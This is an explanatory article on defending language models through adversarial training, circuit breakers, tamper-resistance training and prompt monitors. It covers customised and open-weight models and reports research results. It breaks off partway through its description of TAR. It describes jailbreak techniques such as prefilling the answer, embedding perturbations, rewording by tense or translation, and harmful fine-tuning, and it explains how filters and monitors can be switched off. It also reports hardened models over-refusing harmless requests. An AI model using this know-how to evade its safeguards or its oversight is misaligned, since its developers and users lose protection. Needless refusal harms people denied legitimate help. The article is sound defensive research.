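# Adversarial training and prompt monitoring as defences for customised and community-modified language models

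## Who can change a language model, and where a defence can act

Adversarial training and prompt monitoring are two defences against the misuse of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model while training it, so that it learns to stay safe when real attackers try the same thing later. Monitoring adds a separate component that reads prompts and answers while people use the finished model, and can block, flag or log them. But users usually change the model after the developer has finished it. They give it standing instructions, train it further on their own data, or download it, alter it and publish the result. How much of either defence remains depends on what they changed and on whose computer the model runs.

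### What there is to change

A language model consists of weights, billions of numbers that its developer sets by training. To answer a prompt, a computer combines it with the weights through successive layers of arithmetic, and the last layer gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. The intermediate results are called activations. Anyone who can edit the weights can change the model's answer to any prompt.

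After its initial training on text from the web and other sources, a language model does not consistently refuse harmful requests. Developers therefore train it to do so, which is called refusal training. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists refusal training among the safeguards that remain after a developer publishes the weights. The study also describes it as often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights.

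Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Benign fine-tuning uses harmless data for an ordinary purpose, such as teaching a model a law firm's drafting style; harmful fine-tuning aims to make the model comply with harmful requests. Many people who fine-tune leave the original weights unchanged and train a low-rank adapter, which is a small correction to each large table of weights. A 4,096 by 4,096 table has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 adapter corrects it with 65,536, so people can share the adapter as a small separate file. Merging combines the weights of two or more related models without training, for instance by averaging them. Quantisation stores each weight at lower precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, which slightly changes nearly every weight.

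People mostly make these changes for ordinary reasons, but in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) list low-rank changes, merging and quantisation among the interventions that can impair a model's safety. They add that nobody has yet studied these as attacks on models with built-in tamper resistance, meaning safeguards designed to survive changes to the weights.

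### Four cases of control

Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. A closed model stays on machines its developer controls, and users reach it through the developer's interface. This difference and the kind of change a user makes together define four cases.

In the mildest case, a firm customises an assistant on a provider's service by writing instructions, such as to answer only questions about its products, use a formal tone and never discuss prices. The provider places this text before each user's prompt. The weights do not change, so the model keeps any resistance the provider trained into it, and the provider sees every prompt and answer. Bad instructions can still push the model towards answers it would otherwise refuse, just as any other hostile prompt can.

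A provider may also sell fine-tuning. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains the model on its own machines and serves the altered version. This changes the weights, although the customer never holds them. Casper and colleagues note that several of the studies that broke safeguards by fine-tuning did so through such services. Fine-tuning services also let the provider monitor the training data before using them, although Casper and colleagues consider detecting disguised harmful data an open problem.

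The developer of an open-weight model is no longer involved after release. Someone alters the model and may publish the altered version, called a community-modified model. A host, a company that runs models on its own servers for other people, may then offer it. The host takes the provider's place and can screen prompts and answers, but it may know little about the model. Open models often pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution, across several jurisdictions, and one participant can introduce a harmful behaviour that later ones do not notice.

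Finally, a user can run the same altered model privately. AISI counts this among the benefits of open weights because no data go back to the model's maker, but it also means that nobody else can monitor how the model is used.

| Case | Who can apply adversarial training | Who can run a monitor | Who can switch either off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant customised by written instructions on a provider's service | The provider | The provider; the customer can add a second monitor | The provider, for its own monitor and for the training |
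| Model fine-tuned through a provider's service | The provider, before the customer's fine-tuning and again after it | The provider, on the training data and on live use | The provider, for the monitor; the customer's fine-tuning can wear down the training |
| Modified open-weight model run by a host | The original developer before release; afterwards whoever modifies the model, including the host | The host | The host, for the monitor; whoever modifies the weights, for the training |
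| The same model run privately | The original developer before release; afterwards the user | The user | The user, for both |

Hardware partly determines how much use of a model goes through a host and how much is private. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026) covers a report on open models by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models. The weights of Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for serving it lists 64 or more accelerator chips. Most people who hold a copy cannot run it, so they have to go through a host, which can monitor them. This protection is limited because a user with money can rent the machines and run the model without a monitor, and because weaker models need far less hardware. The best open model that fits on a single chip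 scored 23 points below the top of the index that Mozilla used.

### Adversarial training as a contest inside the training run

The general form of adversarial training comes from work on image classifiers. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it. For a training set of n examples it reads:

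$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)}\; \max_{\delta\in S}\; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x for the input of a training example, and y for its correct output; the sum runs over all n examples. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from y. The perturbation δ is the attacker's change to the input, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. Adversarial training adjusts the weights to minimise the average loss when the attacker makes the change in S that raises the loss most for each example. Ordinary training omits this inner maximisation and minimises the average loss on the unchanged data.

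In practice, the developer alternates between attacking the model and training it. For each batch of examples, an attack algorithm repeatedly changes the inputs in small steps that raise the loss, bringing them back into the allowed set after each step. The developer then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked examples.

If the inner maximum is close to zero for every input, no permitted attack succeeds on any of them. This is a strong guarantee, but two conditions matter for language models. It covers only the attacks in S, and it requires the true inner maximum, which nobody can compute for a large network, so developers use the worst attack their algorithm finds. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points for each of several images and got losses that clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that the algorithm comes close to the worst case,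 at least among attacks that follow the slope of the loss, but granted that isolated worse points might exist. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks correctly classified more than 89% of handwritten digits but only 46% of small colour photographs. These networks were trained to resist such attacks, and the attacker could change each pixel by no more than a small fixed amount.

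For a language model, x is a prompt, y is the answer the developer wants (a refusal, if the request is harmful), and the perturbation can lie in three places. It can lie in the prompt, where S might hold rephrasings, added text or invented scenarios; the plus sign is then only a manner of speaking, since nobody adds numbers to words. It can lie in the internal activity, where the attack algorithm shifts the activations at some layer directly. No one who merely types prompts can do that, but activations vary smoothly, which makes the search for a damaging shift much easier than a search through sentences. Or it can lie in the weights:

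$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\delta\in S}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)} L(\theta+\delta,\, x,\, y)$$

Now S is the set of changes that an attacker could make with, for example, a given number of fine-tuning steps. The inner problem is itself a training run, so developers simulate short attacks and hope that the resistance carries over to longer and different ones. Casper and colleagues call this approach training under tampering and observe that each published method trains against only a narrow class of changes.

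The choice among these three places matters because the outer minimisation returns one particular set of weights, and a customer who fine-tunes the model ends up with another. If S contained only prompts, the training objective did not include resistance after fine-tuning, so it gives no guarantee about the altered model, however small the change. The resistance may still survive, and experiments can test whether it does.

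Many papers use "adversarial fine-tuning" to mean an attack, the harmful fine-tuning of somebody's model. Casper and colleagues do so throughout, and on the same pages they describe "adversarial methods" that developers use as a defence. To avoid confusion, from here on "adversarial training" always means the defence and "harmful fine-tuning" always means the attack.

### Monitors and their two errors

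A monitor inspects a model's prompts, answers or activations (its internal activity) during use. Some monitors are guard models, which are separate language models or classifiers that judge text. Others are activation probes, which are small classifiers that read the main model's activations. A customer who can reach a model only through a provider's service can add their own guard model but not a probe, because the activations stay on the provider's machines.

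Every monitor misses some harmful requests and wrongly flags some harmless ones. Most monitors give each request a score and act when it exceeds a threshold. Whoever runs the monitor can reduce one kind of error by moving the threshold, but this increases the other, and only a better monitor can reduce both. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests wrongly flagged, has to be very low for the monitor to be usable, because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a monitor misses 10% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones but also flags 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. The provider would annoy many customers if it blocked every flagged request, and would need many reviewers if it had people check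 them.

Customisation affects the two errors unevenly. A guard model takes text as input, so it works the same way even if someone has changed the main model's weights. However, it may raise more false alarms when a pesticide maker's everyday questions resemble the ones it was trained to flag. An activation probe is more exposed because it was trained on the original model's activations, which fine-tuning changes.

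### Why the two defences fail in different hands

The main difficulty is private use, shown in the table, because a monitor is a separate program and the person who runs it can stop running it. Casper and colleagues conclude that filters on prompts and answers can be very valuable to release alongside open weights, but that anyone with access to the model can trivially disable them. For that reason, they leave such filters out of their list of technical problems specific to open models. AISI reaches the same conclusion from the provider's side. Monitoring, classifiers and bans on abusive users all require control over access, which a developer gives up by publishing the weights.

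A filter shipped with an open model is still useful, because it fails only against a user who both controls the machine and wants the harmful answer. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) lists three uses for safeguards that anyone can disable: protecting against accidental harm, stopping unskilled people who would misuse the model, and giving downstream developers something to build into products. A company that makes a homework helper from an open model, for example, wants a filter and is better off if the model's developer supplies one that works.

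Adversarial training, by contrast, builds resistance into the weights, so it travels with every copy and cannot be switched off. AISI groups it with defences that users cannot easily separate from the model. But each change to the weights can weaken it, deliberately or by accident, and safeguards of this kind have often failed quickly under outside testing. Casper and colleagues think that anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so developers can only hope to make the job onerous. On that view, evaluations should measure how much data, computing time and skill an attacker needs.

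Closed models are also easier to repair after release than open-weight models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the earlier version. A provider or host can also improve its monitor soon after someone finds a flaw in it. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month, and OpenAI had no way to recall a copy. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a more robust version, but attackers can keep using the old one.

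### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open-weight models trail the frontier by only months, so a defence that works only on a provider's servers cannot be assumed to cover most of the danger. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated the average lag that year at four months. It measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score derived from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, the analysts took the best open model then available and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This test is lenient towards open models. When the analysts instead required the open model to score strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap on the index was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

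The real gap between open and closed models may be wider than four months. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. It also notes that closed laboratories do not always release their best models.

Other estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones are similar. Mozilla estimated a lag of about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, similar overall to GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used another index and counted the days since a public closed model first reached the leading open model's score. The lag was 64 days when the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November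 2026, and it had grown to 93 days by 3 December because no better open model had appeared. This accounts for part of the spread between published figures, since a lag measured on release day is shorter than an average over all days.

The lag affects safety most directly in hacking, where estimates of it are somewhat longer. AISI put it at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's summary page, *Open-weight models*, gives six to seven months as of October 2026. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. The lag is a little longer for models that can run on a home computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within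 a year.

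## Experiments on training against hostile prompts, and what later fine-tuning does to it

A prompt consists of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list, so an attack has to swap whole tokens and check the effect. It can't make the small changes that work against an image classifier. With one of the strongest automated searches, finding a single hostile prompt for a model with 7 billion weights took 20 minutes on a data-centre chip, and a training run needs thousands of such prompts. Much of the research since 2024 has therefore focused on finding attacks to train against that take less computation.

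### Searching for hostile text

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, avoided most of this cost by reusing attacks. Their method, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), keeps a pool of 180 hostile prompts. Each has a target, the opening words of the harmful answer that the attack aims for. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Draw 8 prompts from the pool and continue the search on each for 5 rounds against the current weights.
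2. Update the weights so that the model becomes less likely to produce the target and more likely to refuse.
3. After every 50 updates, restart a fifth of the pool, so that the attacks stay varied.

The second step minimises this loss:

$$L(\theta) \;=\; -\log\bigl(1-p_\theta(t\mid x)\bigr)\;-\;\log p_\theta(r\mid x)\;+\;L_{\text{chat}}(\theta)$$

Here p_θ(t | x) is the probability that the model answers the hostile prompt x with the target t, and r is a fixed refusal. The first term grows as the target becomes more likely, and the second grows as the refusal becomes less likely. L_chat is the ordinary training loss on harmless conversations. Without it, the model can reach a low loss by refusing everything.

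Mazeika and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, for 500 updates, which took 16 hours on eight chips. They then measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that receive a harmful answer. The rate was 5.9% under the same search used in training, while Llama 2 7B Chat, Meta's open chat model, had a rate of 31.8% under that search. The gain was smaller against attacks not used in training, especially those in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. The team concluded that developers may need to train against several different attacks. They count an answer as harmful if the model clearly attempts the task, even if it gets the task wrong, so the rates measure how often a model attempts harmful tasks, not how dangerous its answers are.

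R2D2 also made the model refuse harmless requests. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) found that the model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It also answered harmful requests when they were worded politely. The training prompts were mostly commands, and the model had learned to refuse commands. The usual tests missed this because they measured safety with chat formatting (the markers that an interface puts around a user's message) and usefulness without it.

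### Perturbing embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the search through text with a search through numbers. A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, which an attack can change gradually. Their attack adds a perturbation to every embedding in the prompt and limits its size to between 5% and 10% of an average embedding. Ten small steps are enough to find a perturbation δ that makes a chosen harmful answer ŷ more likely. The outer minimisation is then:

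$$\min_\theta\; -\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\bigr]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_u\bigl[\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)\bigr]$$

The first average runs over harmful prompts x, for which y is a refusal, and the second over harmless prompts x_u with their ordinary answers y_u. This version is called CAT (continuous adversarial training). A variant, CAPO, needs no harmless conversations. It measures how much more the model favours refusing over the harmful answer than a copy of the original model does, and trains that difference towards a fixed value. Overshooting the value raises the loss, which discourages the model from learning to refuse everything. Xhonneux and colleagues report that R2D2 needs at least 299 times as many passes through the network as their own methods.

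Users type text rather than perturbed embeddings, so the method is useful only if the resistance carries over to real text, which it mostly did. CAT reduced the success rate of attacks that rewrite the request to 10% on Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from Mistral 7B, compared with 40% for R2D2. Phi-3-mini, a smaller model, withstood every attack in the main tests after CAPO training. After CAT training, however, rewriting attacks still often succeeded on two of the models. When the researchers repeated CAPO on one model without the perturbations, its robustness did not improve, which is good evidence that the perturbations, rather than the extra training, made the difference.

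They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under text attacks. The published p-value of 0.0075 fits a sample of only four models, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect that training against embedding attacks also gives some protection against text attacks. In a much simplified model, the upper bound on the damage from hostile text falls as the embedding perturbations used in training get larger.

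### Perturbing internal activity

Latent adversarial training applies the perturbation deeper in the network, to the activations. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used this objective:

$$\min_\theta\; \sum_i\; \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\; L\bigl(g_\theta(a_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\bigr)$$

Here a_θ(x) stands for the activations at a chosen layer and g_θ for all the layers after it. The researchers perturb activations because deeper layers represent text more abstractly, so a small shift there may cause a failure that no known prompt triggers. Training against such shifts might protect a model from attacks its developer did not anticipate.

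The evidence for this was much stronger for images than for text. On an image classifier, latent training improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and resistance to 18 unfamiliar attacks by 68% more than training against attacks on the input did. On a text classifier, the advantage was about 1%. The largest model in the study was Llama 2 7B Chat, and the researchers did not test it against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. They planted trojans in it, which are hidden triggers that produce a preset response, and then tried to remove them by further training on clean data. In some configurations, both latent and embedding-space adversarial training made the trojans harder to remove, which is a concern for anyone who hardens a downloaded model without knowing who has modified it.

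Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, tested their method against jailbreaks. During training, their attack perturbs four of the model's layers at once to elicit a specific harmful answer. They combined it with embedding attacks and extra refusal training on Meta's Llama 3 8B. Attacks that write the beginning of the model's answer for it succeeded 48.8% of the time on the original model and 6.8% afterwards. For attacks that search for hostile text, the rate fell from 19.7% to 0.9%. Extra refusal training alone reduced the two rates to 13.5% and 3.9%, so it accounts for most of the improvement, but adding the adversarial training cut the remaining rates by about half or more. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and it still complied with 99.8% of harmless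 requests.

The success rates in that study come from an automated judge built on GPT-4o. When Sheshadri and colleagues read answers themselves, they estimated that in some cases most of the attacks the judge had marked as successful had failed, so the true rates may be lower. However, they also found prompts by hand that broke the hardened Llama 3 model, and the rates leave these out because they cover only a fixed set of automated attacks. In the Llama 2 experiments, the combined method needed over 700 times fewer passes through the network than R2D2, but only about 36 times fewer chip-hours.

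### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, left the attacker out of training altogether. They reasoned that many different prompts can lead to the same harmful answer, and that a model's activations while it writes that answer should be similar whichever prompt produced it. Their method, representation rerouting, changes those activations directly:

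$$L \;=\; c_s\,\max\bigl(0,\;\cos(a_0(x_s),\,a_\theta(x_s))\bigr)\;+\;c_r\,\bigl\|a_0(x_r)-a_\theta(x_r)\bigr\|$$

Here a_0 is the original model's activations and a_θ is those of the model in training. On harmful text x_s, the first term pushes the new activations until they are at right angles to the old ones, which tends to make the model produce nonsense or stop partway. The second term keeps activations unchanged on text x_r, which includes ordinary conversations and, for Llama 3, proper refusals. The weight c_s falls during training while c_r rises, so the emphasis shifts from disrupting harmful answers to preserving everything else. This is not strictly adversarial training, because the loss contains no inner maximisation, but it has the same purpose.

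Zou and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the ordinary chat model, the R2D2 model and the chat model with circuit breakers. The R2D2 model started from the base model rather than the chat model, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the defence.

| Attack success rate in the tests by Zou and colleagues | Chat model | R2D2 | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% |
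| Automated search for hostile text | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| Second language model rewrites the request | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| Attacker writes the beginning of the answer | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |

R2D2 did slightly better than circuit breakers against the attack it was trained on, but it barely helped against the rewriting attack. Circuit breakers substantially reduced every rate in the table, while conversational quality fell only from 7.60 to 7.53 out of 10. On Llama 3 8B, they reduced the average attack success rate from 38.1% to 3.8%.

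Schwinn and Geisler (2024) soon overturned one of these results in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. Their improved embedding attack succeeded on every request, whereas Zou and colleagues had reported success rates of 15.7% for Mistral and 9.6% for Llama 3. It succeeded just as often on three models without circuit breakers, so the defence gave no measurable protection against it. Embedding attacks require access to the weights, so this result matters for open-weight models but hardly at all for a closed model behind a provider's interface. Schwinn and Geisler did not test attacks that use ordinary text, but they mention that other evaluators had begun to get past circuit breakers with handwritten prompts.

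Their paper also illustrates a general problem with these experiments. A low attack success rate can mean that the defence is strong or that the attack was weak, and the people who built the defence usually ran the attack.

### Improvements in 2025 and 2026, and a persistent weakness

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes adversarial training as still the basic defence against jailbreaks, but "not a silver bullet". Later work has mostly tried to train on a wider range of attacks or to make better use of them.

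Dékány and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, trained models against embedding perturbations combined with persuasive rewordings of harmful requests, then tested two attacks not used in training. One succeeded on 87.5% of requests to the undefended Zephyr 7B, but on none to the versions trained with MixAT or CAT. In another test, on Llama 3 8B, MixAT cut the success rate from 94% to 8%, while CAT and latent adversarial training cut it to zero. Training on mixed attacks therefore does not guarantee better protection than these other methods against every new attack.

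Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, kept the existing attacks and changed how training weighs them. CAT and its relatives minimise the average loss, which can be low even if the model fails badly on a few prompts. Their method, WARDEN, gives more weight to the prompts on which the model does worst:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\; \lambda R+(\lambda+\kappa)\,\log\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} e^{\,L_i(\theta)/(\lambda+\kappa)}\Bigr)$$

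L_i is the loss on attacked example i, R limits how far the weighting may depart from equal weights, and κ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. If λ + κ is large, the formula approaches the ordinary average. As λ + κ shrinks, the exponential makes the largest losses dominate. Training adjusts λ according to the current spread of the losses.

WARDEN helped most where the older method had left attack success rates high. On Mistral 7B, it cut the average attack success rate after CAPO training from 44.1% to 20.6%. On Llama 3 8B, one variant of WARDEN reached 0%, but the model then answered only 65% of the harmless test requests, which makes it of little use for a product. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) also addresses excessive refusals, by adding a separate correction after latent training.

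Some of the best published results come from very few test prompts. Zhang and colleagues, like Xhonneux and colleagues before them, tested each attack on only 40 harmful requests because the searches take so much computation. Even if an attack fails on all 40, its true success rate on similar requests could be as high as about 7% (the 95% upper bound). WARDEN lowered the average success rate of four attacks on the MixAT version of Zephyr from 1.25% to 0%, a difference of about two successful attempts in 160.

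The models tested are also small and old. Zhang and colleagues published in May 2026 but used models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 or 8 billion weights, and Xhonneux and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to try models with 70 billion. Mazeika and colleagues found no link between size and robustness within model families from 7 to 70 billion weights. This is mildly reassuring, but those models had their developers' ordinary safety training, so the finding does not show whether adversarial training works equally well on large models.

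A more basic weakness has lasted since R2D2. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) report that adversarially trained models still fail when someone changes the tense of a request or translates it. They attribute this to the training prompts, which cover only a small part of what people might write, even though existing methods search hard for the worst perturbation around each one. This explanation fits the R2D2 model's trouble with polite questions two years earlier. Hu and colleagues use a second language model to generate more varied prompts, perturb their embeddings as in CAT, and report substantially better robustness than earlier methods.

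### Fine-tuning on harmless data

All these results are for models that nobody has fine-tuned since their defensive training ended. Qi and colleagues drew attention to the effects of further fine-tuning in a 2023 paper, with the claim in its title that fine-tuning compromises safety "even when users do not intend to". Later researchers generally credit them with showing that fine-tuning on seemingly harmless data can weaken refusals.

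Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, measured the effect of fine-tuning on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has ordinary safety training. They trained low-rank adapters on four harmless datasets, one with 52,002 general instructions and three with between 476 and 1,131 questions each on law, cybersecurity and electrical engineering. They then attacked each version with three automated methods of searching for hostile text. The attacks succeeded 18.8% of the time on average before fine-tuning. Afterwards, they succeeded 20.0% of the time for engineering, 20.4% for general instructions, and 21.7% for both law and cybersecurity. MMLU scores barely changed, so the models had not become less capable overall.

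These changes are small enough to be due to chance. All the published rates are multiples of 1.25 points, which suggests 80 test requests per attack. If so, the increases for law and cybersecurity each come from seven additional successes in 240 attempts, and the increase for engineering comes from three. The consistency of the results is more persuasive than their size. Across four datasets and three attacks, the success rate rose in ten of the twelve comparisons and stayed the same in the other two. The same test could also detect a large effect, since two deliberately harmful datasets raised the average success rate to 42.5% and 61.7%.

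The training settings may have kept the damage low. Pandey and colleagues used a single learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, and stopped each run once the training loss reached a fixed level. This makes the datasets comparable, but a customer who wants the best performance on a task may choose a higher rate or train for longer. The researchers also used an embedding attack to test versions of the models saved during training. Vulnerability rose and fell with little consistent trend, so customers can't rely on stopping early to preserve safety.

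### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

One explanation is that refusal training is superficial. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research that likens fine-tuning to changing a wrapper around a stable set of abilities. On this view, a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon still has the relevant knowledge, and later fine-tuning can weaken its refusals without teaching it anything harmful.

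A more specific version is that refusal depends on the first few words of the answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues argued this in 2024, and the jailbreak experiments support it. In tests by Zou and colleagues, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 12.4% of plain harmful requests, but 84.9% when the attacker wrote the beginning of the answer. Once the model is past the point where it would normally refuse, little else stops it. Fine-tuning on ordinary tasks teaches a model to start answering immediately, so it changes the words on which refusal depends. With circuit breakers, the two rates in Zou and colleagues' tests were 1.2% and 3.3%. This suggests that a defence that acts throughout the answer might also survive fine-tuning better, although the experiment did not test fine-tuning.

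Other researchers look for the cause in the customer's data. According to Pandey and colleagues, He and colleagues (2024) compared harmless and harmful examples by the activations they produce and by their gradients, the directions in which they push the weights during training. A harmless example whose gradient resembles that of a harmful one moves the model the same way, whatever its subject. This could explain why a dataset can do damage even when a person or a text-only filter would find nothing wrong with it. Overlap in subject matter is a poorer guide. Cybersecurity questions plausibly resemble requests for help with hacking, but legal questions did just as much harm in the experiment by Pandey and colleagues. The experiment's six datasets, two of them deliberately harmful, are too few to establish which property of harmless data matters.

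These explanations apply to adversarially trained models too. Xhonneux et al. and Zou et al. both added their defences as low-rank adapters, which many customers also use. The defence is a small enough change that ordinary fine-tuning could offset it, but a customer's adapter will not necessarily do so, since the two may change the weights in unrelated directions.

### Fine-tuning a model that has already been hardened

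The most direct test would be to fine-tune an adversarially trained model on harmless data and then repeat the original jailbreaks. The main experiments on R2D2, CAT, latent training and circuit breakers did not include this test. Pandey and colleagues fine-tuned a model and attacked it again, but that model had not been adversarially trained.

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several hardened versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct on harmless data, then scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. A version with an extended form of circuit breakers averaged 0.26, against 0.35 for the model without added defences, but this advantage vanished under harmful fine-tuning. For each model, the researchers tried 40 combinations of training settings and reported the most harmful result that left general ability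 largely intact. The scores therefore show how much damage an unlucky choice of settings can do, and a typical customer would probably do less.

Even so, the hardened model may have started from a lower score and lost just as much, so the gap between 0.26 and 0.35 does not show that its defence eroded more slowly. The test also measured answers to harmful requests after fine-tuning, but did not rerun the optimised jailbreaks that circuit breakers had resisted before fine-tuning. A developer can therefore quote a low jailbreak rate for the model it releases, but a customer who fine-tunes that model has to measure the rate again.

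## Experiments on training against changes to the weights

Some developers simulate harmful fine-tuning during training, rather than training only against hostile prompts. They fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful data, check how it answers harmful requests, and adjust the original so that the next attacked copy answers more safely. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues surveyed fifteen defences against harmful fine-tuning in *A Few Steps Further* (2026), twelve of them from 2025 or later. Most aim to stop the attacked model from learning harmful behaviour. Three let it learn but try to make it lose its general ability in the process, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

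### A toy example with one weight

Suppose a model has a single weight w, and its loss on safe behaviour is (w − 2)²/2. Ordinary training settles at w = 2, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0. Harmful fine-tuning then lowers w by 3, to −1, and the loss rises to 4.5.

A developer who expects this attack can minimise an equal mixture of the loss before it and the loss after it:

$$\tfrac12\cdot\frac{(w-2)^2}{2}\;+\;\tfrac12\cdot\frac{(w-3-2)^2}{2}$$

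The first part is lowest at w = 2 and the second at w = 5, so training settles halfway, at w = 3.5, where the loss is 1.125. The attack moves the weight to 0.5, where the loss is also 1.125, so the attack no longer does any damage. However, the model is less safe in normal use than an ordinary model, whose loss was 0.

The defence also depends on how strong an attack the developer simulated. If the real attack lasts twice as long and lowers w by 6, the defended model ends at −2.5 with a loss of 10.125. That is better than the undefended model's 18, but nine times the loss the developer trained for. More generally, let the developer simulate a shift of size s and put a weight of α on the attacked loss, and let the real attack have size t. Training settles at w = 2 + αs, and the losses are:

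$$\text{normal use: }\frac{(\alpha s)^2}{2}\qquad\qquad \text{after the attack: }\frac{(t-\alpha s)^2}{2}$$

Preparing for the longer attack (s = 6, α = ½) cuts the loss after that attack to 4.5, but it also raises the loss in normal use to 4.5, four times as high as before. The direction of the attack also matters. If an attacker finds a way to do harm by raising w by 3, the model with w = 3.5 ends up with a loss of 10.125, compared with 4.5 for an undefended model.

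The toy loss has the same curvature everywhere, so the only possible defence is to move away from the best point. A real model has billions of weights, so training may reach a region where the loss is low and also rises slowly in the direction of the attack. This would protect the model with little increase in loss. Only experiments can show how often that happens.

### TAR

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) and tested it on Llama 3 8B Instruct. They used it to build one kind of model that lacks expert knowledge relevant to biological, chemical or cyber weapons and is meant not to regain it through fine-tuning, and another that is meant to keep refusing harmful requests.

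Training starts from an ordinary safeguard, which need not resist tampering. For the knowledge models, the researchers trained the activations on hazardous text to line up with fixed random vectors, which scrambles what the model can do with such text. The main phase then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a simulated attack from a small set. The attacks in the set differ in their data and learning rate.
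2. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps. This is the inner loop.
3. At intervals along the way, measure on separate data how unsafe the copy has become, and compute the gradient that would make it safer.
4. Discard the copy and apply these gradients to the original weights, together with a gradient that preserves ordinary ability. This is one step of the outer loop.

The outer loop minimises:

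$$\min_\theta\;\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\bigl[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\bigr]\;+\;\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[L_{\text{LM}}(\theta,x)+\|h_\theta(x)-h_{\theta_0}(x)\|^2\bigr]$$

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and L_TR measures how unsafe they are. The second average is over harmless text x. L_LM is the ordinary training loss, and the squared term keeps the activations h close to those the model had before the main phase, when its weights were θ₀. The two λ coefficients set the balance between the terms, much as α does in the toy example.

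Doing step 4 exactly would take a great deal of computation. A small change to the original weights also changes the path the attack takes, so the exact gradient has to be traced back through all 64 updates. TAR avoids this by treating the difference between the attacked copy and the original as a fixed shift. It computes the gradient at the attacked copy and applies it to the original weights.

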